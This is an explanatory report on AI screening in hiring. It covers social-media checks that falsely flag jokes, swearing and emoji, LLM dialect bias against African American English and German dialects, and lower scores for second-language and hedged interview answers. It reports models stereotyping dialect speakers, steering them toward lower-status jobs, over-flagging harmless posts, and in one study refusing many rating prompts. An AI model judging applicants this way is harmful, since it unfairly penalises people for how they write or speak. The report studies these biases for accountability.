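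The bigotry flag was a false positive in the strict sense. Flagging a swear word as bad language was accurate but gave the employer no useful information.

We can't estimate an error rate from this one case. People shared the report because it was absurd, and nobody has published a random sample of Fama's reports to compare it with. Fama has since dropped the "good" and "bad" labels. Around the time the story spread, Twitter suspended Fama's access to its data feed because Twitter's rules banned using the feed for background checks. Fama said it still had some access to Twitter data.

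A similar, more recent complaint is less well supported. Redact, which sells privacy software, relays a Reddit user's account of a check by Sterling, another screening company. Sterling reportedly marked the user "consider" for liking a photo from a "No Kings" protest and a comment containing a swear word. Heilweil mentions lawsuits against the background-check company Checkr, but they concern a different mistake. The plaintiffs said Checkr had attributed other people's criminal records to them.

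### How often models flag harmless posts

In *Hatemoji*, an early test of emoji, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 short statements, called HatemojiCheck, and ran them through Perspective with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective wrongly flagged about 35% of the 1,276 harmless statements.

Perspective's false positives came mainly from the names of groups, and emoji had little effect on what it flagged. It flagged 65% of plain statements such as "My new manager is [group]", which contain no emoji, and 75% of statements such as "[group] are nothing but" followed by a heart. When Kirk and colleagues replaced the group's name with an emoji, Perspective flagged none of the "I love" statements, but it also missed 86% of the "I hate" ones.

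Training on emoji mostly helped Kirk and colleagues' own model catch hateful statements. After one round of training, the share it missed fell from 23% to about 10%, while the share of harmless statements it flagged fell only from 20% to 17.5%. The researchers designed the statements to expose weaknesses, so these rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts.

Google is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, so tests of LLMs now matter more. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three LLMs on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two people had judged 3,746 of the comments harmless.

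| Model | Harmless comments flagged | Harmful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2% | 28.0% |

Muminovic examined samples of the errors but gives no separate rate for jokes. Claude's false positives were often sarcasm, roasts and exaggeration. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", and all three models wrongly flagged "Y'all are so toxic". The three models shared only 12 false positives, so most of the errors depended on which model was used.

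A rate of 2% or 4% per post sounds low, but small error rates compound over one person's posts just as they do over several filters in a row. If a model wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless posts, and its errors are independent, the chance that an applicant with *n* harmless posts gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At Claude's rate of 2.2%, someone with 100 harmless posts has an 89% chance of at least one false flag. Even at 0.1%, someone with 1,000 harmless posts has a 63% chance. Both figures assume that errors are independent. The true chances should be lower because a person who swears in one post tends to swear in others, and comments on abusive videos are harder to judge than most, so errors cluster. Even so, an employer that received every raw flag would see at least one for a large share of harmless applicants.

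Fama reports finding misconduct for only 1 in 15 candidates. If that counts everyone it flagged, it wrongly flagged at most about 7% of candidates, so something in its process, whether narrower categories, a better classifier or the analysts, removes nearly all such errors. Fama doesn't publish how many of its findings are wrong.

Newer models make a related mistake. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". All seven LLMs in the study had this bias. The study didn't test humour, but people usually say "you" when they tease a friend, so the bias is likely to affect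 friendly banter.

### Why models misread jokes and emoji

One explanation is that models interpret words literally. In the error analysis in *Commander-GPT* (2025), a model classified a post saying that a welcome centre "is hopping today" as sincere, though the place was probably empty. A literal reading can lead a model to flag a friendly joke or miss a cruel one. In Muminovic's test, GPT-4.1 did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile". The toxicity detector in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) missed 24 of 112 toxic posts, and 10 of the missed posts used sarcasm or mild derision. An employer can't fix this just by telling the model to be lenient with jokes, because some abuse is phrased as a joke.

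Besides taking jokes literally, a model can apparently go wrong by reading mockery into posts where there was none. In *Irony in Emojis*, Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025) asked GPT-4o how likely it would be to use each of 82 emoji ironically. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average was 2.21. The human average was 1.73, based on how ironic five students had found Chinese social media posts containing those emoji. GPT-4o therefore associated emoji with irony more than people did. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, and GPT-4o's training data was mostly English, so this is weak evidence about English posts.

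Classifiers also confuse swearing with hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that classifiers scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of those tweets were profane or aggressive but didn't target a protected group. Fama's bigotry flag on the "Big Dick Energy" post looks like the same error.

Critics most often blame missing context for these errors. Each model in Muminovic's test saw one comment at a time, and Muminovic expects that adding the earlier messages would remove many of the errors. Yue and Vance's results suggest that more context may not always help. Haiku wrongly found that toxicity rises deeper in a thread, where people say "you" more, and showing it the comment being answered increased this distortion. A screening firm that collects likes has even less context, because a like doesn't show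 whether the person agreed with the post, found it funny or wanted to find it again.

Emoji also have no fixed meaning. *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026) compared Chinese users aged 18 to 25 with users over 40 and found that they interpreted the [Smile] and [Bye] emoji in opposite ways. The older group was more confident of knowing what emoji mean. Kirk and colleagues note that Twitter users commonly used the "person wearing a turban" emoji for Muslims, though a Sikh applicant might well use it for Sikhs. A model that learns one meaning of an emoji will misread people who use it differently.

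### Human judgement as a baseline

People also make these mistakes, but they made fewer in the one direct comparison. Yue and Vance compared individual crowd workers' ratings with the majority rating of the other workers. Individual workers wrongly flagged 6% of comments without "you" and 10% of comments that used it four or more times, a much smaller rise than Haiku's.

NC State's *Study Highlights Pitfalls Associated With 'Cybervetting' Job Candidates* describes interviews by Steve McDonald and colleagues with 61 HR professionals about looking up candidates online. The interviewees mostly judged moral character rather than toxicity, and they seldom looked for anything related to job tasks. One said that his organisation had no problem with employees drinking but didn't want to see alcohol in their photos, which is close to the rule behind Fama's "bad" labels on Moore's likes. The interviews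 suggest that a human reviewer won't necessarily remove a flag just because the post is harmless. But they didn't measure reactions to jokes or emoji, so they can't show whether a recruiter would have been more lenient than the software. McDonald expects software makers to build recruiters' prejudices into their products.

### Whether the errors are unequal

There is good evidence that models wrongly flag some jokes and harmless posts, but much weaker evidence that they do so more often for protected groups. None of these tests compared false flags on jokes or emoji by the writer's race, age or first language, and none used real job applicants.

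HatemojiCheck offers the closest evidence on unequal false positives. It found that Perspective's false positive rates were uneven across six groups, with women and disabled people standing out. As in the audits of moderation services, the groups reflect who the statements were about, not who wrote them. At most, the result suggests that an applicant who jokes about being disabled may be flagged more often than one who jokes about football.

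Age is another plausible source of unequal errors, since the two age groups on WeChat used the same emoji differently. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to imagine an older user, its irony ratings fell. A screening model that doesn't know the writer's age may interpret an older person's smiling emoji as if a young person had sent it. No one has tested whether this leads to more flags for older applicants.

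Humour and dialect are also hard to separate. Two of the harmless comments in Muminovic's examples contain "can't sing for nothing" and "ain't even real", grammar common in AAE and several other varieties of English. The models may have reacted to the joke, the grammar or both.

The only direct comparison of two people is an anecdote, and two people are far too few to establish a pattern. Gizmodo reported that Predictim, a service that rated babysitters from their social media, gave a Black babysitter a worse rating than a white friend of the reporter "who routinely spews vulgarities". Predictim replied that race wasn't an input to the algorithm. Axios' *"Extreme vetting" for hiring* reports that both Predictim and Fama withheld race and gender from their training data. Withholding race doesn't rule out racial bias, because the wording of a post can reveal its writer's background.

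### What an applicant can see and dispute

In the United States, an applicant's main protection against a mistaken report is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 law that covers background-check companies as well as credit bureaus. The law firm Fisher Phillips sets out the steps in *Employers Turn to AI to Screen Candidates' Social Media*. Before a third party prepares a report on an applicant's character or reputation, the employer must disclose the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer must provide a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights. If the employer then rejects the applicant, it must send another notice.

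Applicants can also go to the screening company directly. According to *Fama Technologies*, an entry on the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, people can ask to see any file Fama holds on them. If they dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete, the company must conduct a reasonable investigation free of charge. The CFPB suggests that applicants ask for the screening company's name when they give permission for the check.

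These rights are better suited to correcting a mistaken criminal record than a misread joke. An applicant can prove that a conviction in the report belongs to someone else. If the report puts a real screenshot under the heading "intolerance", though, the quotation is accurate and only the label is wrong. The applicant could argue that the report is incomplete without the rest of the conversation, but the company may answer that the label is a matter of judgement. Explaining the post to the employer may work better, and Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask for an explanation because a post could be satire or a quotation.

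The steps that Fisher Phillips describes apply when a third party supplies the report, so an employer that runs its own classifier over public posts may not have to follow them. That boundary is in dispute, and Fisher Phillips cites a recent lawsuit against Eightfold as a sign that courts may interpret the requirements broadly for AI tools. Heilweil points out that even where the FCRA clearly applies, nothing guarantees that the company that supplied the report will correct it while the job is still open.

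## Experiments that keep the content and change the dialect

A matched-guise test isolates the effect of dialect by changing only the language variety, whereas Ghimire's benchmark couldn't separate that effect from those of topic and tone. The psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the method in 1960. They played recordings in two languages and asked listeners to judge each speaker's character, without telling them that the same bilingual people had recorded both. If listeners found a speaker less intelligent in one language, the difference had to come from their attitude to that language. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 version in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in SAE, AAE and Chicano English. In mostly White areas, the speaker got substantially fewer appointments when using AAE or Chicano English.

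Tests of language models use written text instead of recordings. The researcher takes a matched pair, such as "My manager be asking me to train the new people" and "My manager often asks me to train the new people", and puts each sentence into a prompt such as "A person who says '...' tends to be". The test records how probable the model considers a next word, such as "reliable". Repeating this over many texts gives a score for each word:

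score = average of ln(probability after the AAE text ÷ probability after the SAE text)

If the model gives "reliable" a probability of 1% after the SAE sentence and 0.8% after the AAE one, the score for this pair is ln 0.8, or −0.22. The negative score means the model associates the word more with SAE. The method can detect differences too small to change the model's answer, so a nonzero score doesn't prove that the model would treat an applicant differently.

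### Traits, jobs and human feedback

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes experiments on 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used one set of 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, and another of 2,000 randomly sampled AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated meanings. The unmatched tweets are less controlled but more realistic, because dialect and topic often go together. The two sets gave similar results and the researchers pooled them, so their main figures partly reflect topic.

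The researchers took their trait adjectives from a series of studies of American racial stereotypes that began in 1933. GPT-4 associated African American English (AAE) most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt instead named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers also tested eight features of AAE separately, including habitual "be", "ain't" and spelling "-ing" as "-in". Each one triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

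The job test comes closest to hiring. The models matched occupations to the writers of the tweets. The average score across 84 occupations, a log ratio, was −0.046, which makes the average occupation about 4.5% less probable for an AAE writer. The drop was modest but uneven. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the occupations least associated with AAE, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. In a regression on 65 occupations, this association explained about 19% of the variation in prestige, and the jobs more associated with AAE tended to be less prestigious.

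Hofmann and colleagues also found that human-feedback training, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide further training, reduced open prejudice against African Americans without measurably reducing prejudice against the dialect. They compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it. When African Americans were named explicitly, the favourability of the adjectives the models linked to them rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For adjectives triggered by dialect alone, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance.

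Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because people recognise it, but have no comparable step for dialect. Training may also do little to reduce bias against AAE speakers, or even worsen it, because it often relies on a reward model, which learns from human ratings and then grades another model's answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding from *Rejected Dialects* (2025) that reward models tend to disprefer AAE texts and are about 4% less accurate on them on average.

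Larger models understood AAE better than smaller ones but showed more dialect prejudice. This seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues' finding that larger models changed their hate-speech verdicts less often when the dialect changed. The difference between the tasks likely explains this. Deciding whether a post is hateful depends on understanding it, which larger models do better, while judging the writer's character invites stereotyping.

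### Rating texts alone and side by side

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 matched pairs but asked for ratings instead of measuring only word probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model listed as GPT-4.0-mini, presumably GPT-4o-mini, rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, which formed six opposed pairs such as intelligence and stupidity. The models rated each tweet either alone or beside its counterpart, and the prompt either named the dialects or did not. Each rating was the most common answer from five runs.

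The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference by how much the differences vary:

*d* = mean of (SAE rating − AAE rating) ÷ standard deviation of those differences

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive *d* means the SAE versions got higher ratings, which is an advantage when the trait is intelligence and a disadvantage when it is stupidity. If the differences follow a normal curve, a *d* of 0.6 means the SAE version scores higher in roughly 73% of pairs.

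When the models rated each tweet alone and the dialects weren't named, they favoured SAE on nearly every trait. In all three models, the effect was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation and below 0.2 for determination. Most gaps grew when the models rated tweets side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects were 52% larger on average and exceeded 0.5 on every trait except determination, up from 67% of traits when it rated tweets alone. The table gives average side-by-side ratings for half of the traits, with SAE first.

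| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.57 / 3.23 | 2.70 / 4.11 |

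Among the remaining figures, GPT-4.0-mini's averages for incoherence go the other way, at 2.80 for SAE and 2.22 for AAE. Kondapally and colleagues write that this model favoured SAE on negative traits too, so they may have swapped the two numbers.

The results for single pairs are harder to interpret. The researchers also averaged the size of the difference in each pair, ignoring its direction, and treated any result above zero as evidence of bias. But the models often changed their ratings when asked again about the same tweet, which would produce a result above zero by itself. Their ratings were also less stable for AAE. DeepSeek-V3's consistency when rating intelligence was 0.71 for SAE tweets and 0.56 for AAE tweets. An AAE writer near a threshold would therefore be more likely than an SAE writer to pass on one run and fail on the next.

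These results matter for hiring because employers often need a ranking. An employer who can interview only ten of 200 applicants may ask a model to compare them with each other, which is one of the formats Roy and colleagues tested. A small gap often doesn't change whether an applicant passes a threshold, but it can decide who ranks first. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside hiring. LLM judges were more easily swayed by superficial qualities, such as an authoritative tone, when they compared two texts than when they judged each alone.

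But the comparison may not explain all of the increase. The prompt for single tweets asked only about "the content", while the side-by-side prompt labelled the two sets of ratings "Person 1" and "Person 2", which could lead the model to judge the writers. Llama-3.1-8B also refused about 40% of the single-tweet prompts but only 11% of the side-by-side ones, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. And the tweets in each pair had the same meaning, so the model had little to compare except wording. Real applicants also differ in experience, and a model that can compare it may give dialect less weight.

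The increase didn't appear in every model either. Kondapally and colleagues also tested Llama 3-8B and a model they label Llama 3.2-8B. Both favoured SAE, but when the dialects weren't named, their preference in side-by-side comparisons was weaker than Llama-3.1-8B's, and comparison didn't consistently widen the gap. An employer would have to test the model it uses.

### Fine-tuning on matched pairs

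Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the gap with counterfactual fine-tuning, which trains a model to give matched texts the same rating. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using its own rating of each SAE tweet when shown alone as the correct answer for both versions. They chose the SAE ratings because these were less negative, not because they considered SAE the better variety.

When the model rated each tweet on its own, the training reduced *d* for half of the traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence. The gap grew for intelligence, determination, articulation, sophistication, aggression and rudeness. When the model rated tweets side by side, the gap shrank only for determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression, and grew for the other eight traits. By these results, the training made the model less fair on intelligence and articulation, the two traits most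 like what a hiring score measures. However, the paper's introduction lists both among the traits that improved, so it's unclear how far the training helped. Telling the model in the prompt to ignore dialect produced small and inconsistent changes.

### Naming the dialect

When the prompt stated which tweet was in which dialect, the side-by-side gaps grew further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, who found much less prejudice when the prompt was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues' explicit prompts named a racial group rather than a dialect. A model could learn to speak well of Black people and still treat "AAVE" as a label for bad English, so both results can be right. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rated tweets alone, however, their gaps were smaller with the dialect label than without it.

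*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), which Hofmann co-wrote, supports this explanation. The study tested ten models on seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. The researchers took 350 passages from dialect Wikipedias, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and asked a native speaker to correct the translations. Each prompt presented two writers, either through matched passages or through a description such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The model then linked adjectives to the writers or made a decision about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

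Bui and colleagues scored the decisions from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that every decision followed the stereotype. With matched passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions about education and jobs, so more than 95% of the time it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education. Naming the dialect usually produced even more bias than showing it. Across all the decision tasks, the two methods differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 88% of those. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

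The researchers also checked whether the models were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. They altered about half the words in standard German text and repeated the adjective test. The models were more biased against real dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the whole effect.

A score of 0.91 doesn't mean that GPT-5 Mini would reject nearly every dialect speaker who applied to be a psychiatrist. The task gave the model two writers and two jobs but no qualifications, so even a slight preference could decide almost every case. The passages were also encyclopedia articles written entirely in dialect, and a German applicant is unlikely to write a cover letter that way.

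### Newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the widest test of newer models. It covered 19, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used short personal introductions and messages instead of tweets. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. On average, they labeled the AAE introductions "hireable" 30.5 percentage points less often. This gap appeared in all 19 models and was statistically significant in 14. For professional tone, the average gap was 77 points.

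The professional-tone result is easier to defend than the hireability result, since many human readers would also call AAE informal in an office. Hiring depends on more than tone, and the other relevant content was the same in both versions. When Törnberg instead changed the name in a text, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable, by 3 points on average. An employer that audited one of these models only by changing names could conclude that it favoured Black applicants. However, the dialect result for hireability is based on just 15 pairs of introductions. Törnberg created them by applying a list of AAE features, and real applicants may use fewer of those features.

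Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, repeated parts of Hofmann and colleagues' work using three smaller models and 15 pairs of texts, each pair with one version in African American English (AAE) and one in Standard American English (SAE). When asked to choose between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE writers and 8 of the 15 SAE writers. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference. Some of the pairs differ in more than dialect. In one, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", and the added "hell" could itself affect the model's choice.

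Abdullah and Orji found much smaller effects in ten models with publicly released weights. They measured word probabilities in three housing decisions, using 260 of the tweets from the earlier studies. For negative words, the overall effect against AAE was 0.18. In the scenario most like job screening, where a landlord assesses a tenant, the models were just 3% more likely to use a negative word for an AAE writer. But they were about 20% less likely to use a positive one, and the words with the largest drops included "trustworthy", "capable" and "reliable", which describe qualities that employers also look for.

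Even these small effects may be partly noise. Abdullah and Orji repeated the test with meaningless differences, such as whether a person liked red or blue, and the scores still moved. Across all the dialects they tested, changing the dialect moved scores between 1.03 and 1.51 times as much as the meaningless differences did. They rely more on which words changed, and on the similar pattern across models, than on the size of the effect.

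Dialect bias has therefore persisted in models released as late as 2025, but its size depends heavily on the question and the method. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### From trait ratings to rejected applicants

Most of these experiments used tweets, and the SAE versions often changed more than the dialect. In one of Kondapally and colleagues' examples, the AAE tweet has "up stairs" as two words, little punctuation and "nite nite" at the end. The SAE version corrects all of these and changes the grammar too. In the side-by-side test, the SAE version got 4 for articulation and the AAE version got 2, but both got the same marks for intelligence, determination and politeness. Some of the articulation gap must come from careless typing, which an employer might reasonably care about in a job that involves writing. But Hofmann and colleagues' tests of single features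 show that dialect matters even without careless typing.

The dialect penalty for a typical job application should be well below the one for a typical tweet in these experiments, because applications usually contain fewer AAE features, and Hofmann and colleagues found weaker stereotypes in texts with fewer of them. Many AAE speakers switch to SAE in formal writing, and some applicants have an LLM polish their cover letters, which tends to remove dialect. Résumés consist largely of job titles, dates and sentence fragments, with little grammar to mark a dialect. As with the moderation benchmarks, the results apply better to social media checks, but only if the screening model judges character rather than just looking for threats or abuse.

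A lower rating also isn't a rejection. Suppose a screening model scores applicants from 1 to 5 and communication counts for 20% of the total. DeepSeek-V3's side-by-side gap in articulation was 1.48 points, which would lower an AAE writer's total by

0.20 × 1.48 = 0.30

Only applicants who would otherwise pass by less than 0.3 points would fail because of dialect. The loss in score would be larger if dialect also lowered the marks for intelligence or motivation, and smaller if the model had evidence of the applicant's skills. None of these studies gave a model complete applications in two dialects and counted the rejections, so the size of the effect in a real hiring process is unknown. Abdullah and Orji add that bias in word probabilities has poorly predicted bias in a model's actual uses.

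Interview answers are probably the second most common source of dialect in what screening models read, after social media. People can't edit their speech as they can a letter, and an accurate transcript keeps their grammar. It also leaves out most of the spelling and punctuation errors that complicate the tweet experiments, so a matched-guise test on transcripts would better isolate the penalty for dialect.

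## Second-language English in interview scoring and AI-text detection

People who learned English as a second language can lose out at two stages of screening. A model that scores their interview answers may mark them down for how they speak, and an AI-text detector may wrongly label their writing as machine-made. The evidence on scoring is thin but worrying. Detectors appeared to make this mistake very often in 2023, but at least the leading commercial products now appear to make it much less.

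### Indian and UK interview transcripts

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) compared how LLMs scored real interview answers from India and from the UK and Ireland. The researchers recruited 200 people who were looking for work: 100 Indian students at the researchers' own university, all aged 18 to 23 and professionally fluent in English, and 100 people living in the UK or Ireland whose first language was English. Each person recorded answers to five common first-round interview questions, such as "Tell me about yourself", with no particular job in mind. The researchers transcribed the recordings with speech-recognition software, which can make more errors on non-Western accents, and replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders.

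GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Both models were prompted to act as a recruiter and not to guess at the candidate's background. Technical faults ruled out a few recordings, leaving 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK ones.

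Rao and colleagues tested the gap with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every Indian transcript with every UK one. Dividing the test statistic by the number of pairs gives the share of pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, with ties counting as half. For GPT-4o's hireability scores, this is

2,284.5 ÷ (99 × 95) = 0.24

so the UK transcript came out ahead in 76% of pairs. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

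| Measure | UK transcript ahead, GPT-4o | UK transcript ahead, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% |

With no gap, every figure would be 50%. Only Gemini's result for self-promotion was small enough to be chance.

In a separate test, the researchers changed only the names. They gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, which signalled a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores didn't differ significantly by region or caste. Gender had a small effect on two measures, but it disappeared in the follow-up comparisons. All the names were Indian, so the test can't show whether a British name would have raised the scores. As with Törnberg's results, an audit that changed only names could miss a penalty for a way of speaking.

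### Whether the two groups answered equally well

Different people gave the two sets of answers, so part of the gap may be a real difference in quality. The Indian participants were all students. Half of the UK participants were 30 or older, and 36 of them weren't students, so many had more experience to draw on for questions about leadership or past work. The Indian group came from a single university and the UK group from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, though Rao and colleagues describe both as randomly selected job seekers. They didn't ask human recruiters to rate the answers, so we don't know whether a person would have seen the same gap.

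The researchers used a regression to check whether measurable features of the language explained the gap, controlling for vocabulary range, sentence length, reading ease, and the frequency of hedging and assertive words. UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling. Storytelling means describing a past situation and what you did about it, so work experience probably helps most on this measure. It also shows the largest gap, which is a reason to suspect that experience accounts for some of the difference.

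The regression also contains a clue about what the models reward. Rao and colleagues report that the models penalised both long sentences and easy language. Reading ease, however, already includes sentence length:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the hireability regression, each extra word per sentence lowered the score by 0.014, and each extra point of reading ease lowered it by 0.016. But an extra word per sentence also reduces reading ease by 1.015 points, which adds 0.016 back, so sentence length made practically no difference. Longer words went with higher scores, by about 0.14 points for each extra 0.1 syllables per word. If that pattern holds up, a speaker who knows the short word for something but not the long one would lose points, whatever country they come from.

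It is uncertain how far this applies to second-language speakers in general. Many Indians grow up using English, and Indian English has its own conventions, so the study may have measured a reaction to a national variety or an interview style rather than to imperfect English. The study suggests there may be a considerable bias, but a convincing test would need to compare two versions of the same answers.

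### Hedged answers and missing articles

In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) ran such a test, mainly on hedging, the use of words that soften a claim, such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and wrote a good answer to each. GPT-4o produced hedged versions, and the researchers checked by hand that the content was the same. In each simulated interview, an LLM gave answers to ten random questions scores from 1 to 5, then decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. Each of seven LLMs ran 20 interviews with hedged answers and 20 with confident ones.

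Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which seems to be the same gap as a share of the lower score. All seven models scored the confident answers higher and advanced those candidates more often. The average hedged answer fell below the researchers' pass mark of 3.0 with every model, while the average confident answer passed with six of the seven.

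The models' written explanations covered more than tone. Llama 3.3 70B credited the candidate with at least basic technical competence in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones.

Some of the pairs weren't quite equal. In one, the confident candidate handles several projects at once by using "task management tools" and setting clear priorities, while the hedged candidate tries to prioritise tasks by urgency and impact but doesn't mention any tools. In an example the researchers used in a later prompt, "I know how to use Python and SQL" becomes "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL", which an interviewer could reasonably take as a weaker claim. The hedges were also unusually dense. One answer has a single "I think" in 18 words, or about 56 hedges per 1,000 words. A study of real job interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite found 22.1 per 1,000 words for women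 and 20.3 for men.

Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedging because women do it more, but a 9% difference in frequency would produce a much smaller gap between women and men than the study found between its two sets of answers. The study gives no comparable count for second-language speakers. In Rao and colleagues' regression, hedging had no significant effect, so it probably doesn't explain the lower Indian scores.

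A smaller experiment in the same paper tests second-language English more directly. Speakers of Korean and many Slavic languages often leave out "the" and "a" in English because their own languages have no articles. The researchers removed the articles from the answers and scored them again. The scores changed by a statistically significant amount in four of the seven models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Command R+ and Gemma 2. Phi-4 just missed the usual cutoff for significance, and OLMoE and a small DeepSeek model showed no significant change. Kharchenko and colleagues interpret the changes as bias against the accent, but they report only the significance tests and not how many points the answers lost, so the drop could be too small to matter to an applicant.

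They also tried to remove the hedging penalty in three steps. They first told the models to ignore hedging. Next, they added examples of equivalent answers and told the models to explain their reasoning before scoring. Finally, they fine-tuned the models to give the confident and hedged versions of an answer the same score. The table shows how many points higher the confident answers scored.

| Model | Original gap | With instruction, examples and reasoning | After fine-tuning |
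|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.30 | 0.96 | not trained |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| OLMoE | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Command R+ | 0.61 | 0.55 | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The prompts helped some models and made two others slightly worse. The reported 66% reduction from fine-tuning compares an average over five models with an average over seven, and the two missing models include the most biased one. For the five models the researchers could train, the average gap fell 59%, from 0.55 to 0.23, which is still a big improvement. However, a model that gave every answer a 3 would have no gap at all, and the results don't show whether the fine-tuned models could still tell a good answer from a bad one.

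All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most of those in the hedging study were small. Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would score the same answers.

### Grammar errors and human readers

People mark down grammar errors too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five admissions officers at an American master's programme each rate up to 100 application essays on a six-point scale. An LLM separately scored the essays on seven qualities, including grammar, and the researchers estimated how much each quality contributed to the officers' ratings. Grammar scores ran from 1 (11 or more surface errors) to 5 (at most one). Each extra grammar point added an estimated 0.21 points to an officer's rating, so an essay scoring 1 for grammar would be rated about 0.8 points lower than one scoring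 5, with everything else equal. That difference is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 0.25 to 1.4 points.

The weights let the researchers score thousands of other essays as the officers would have. This is a sensible way to build a screening model, but the model copies whatever the human readers cared about, including missing articles such as "a" and "the".

### When a lower score is an error

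Whether a lower score is a mistake depends on the job. Translators, copywriters and support agents who write to customers need accurate English, so a model that marks down their errors is measuring a skill the job requires. A software engineer or laboratory technician usually needs only enough English to understand colleagues and be understood. Lowering such an applicant's score for a missing "the" is an error in the same sense as a false flag, because the applicant could do the job just as well.

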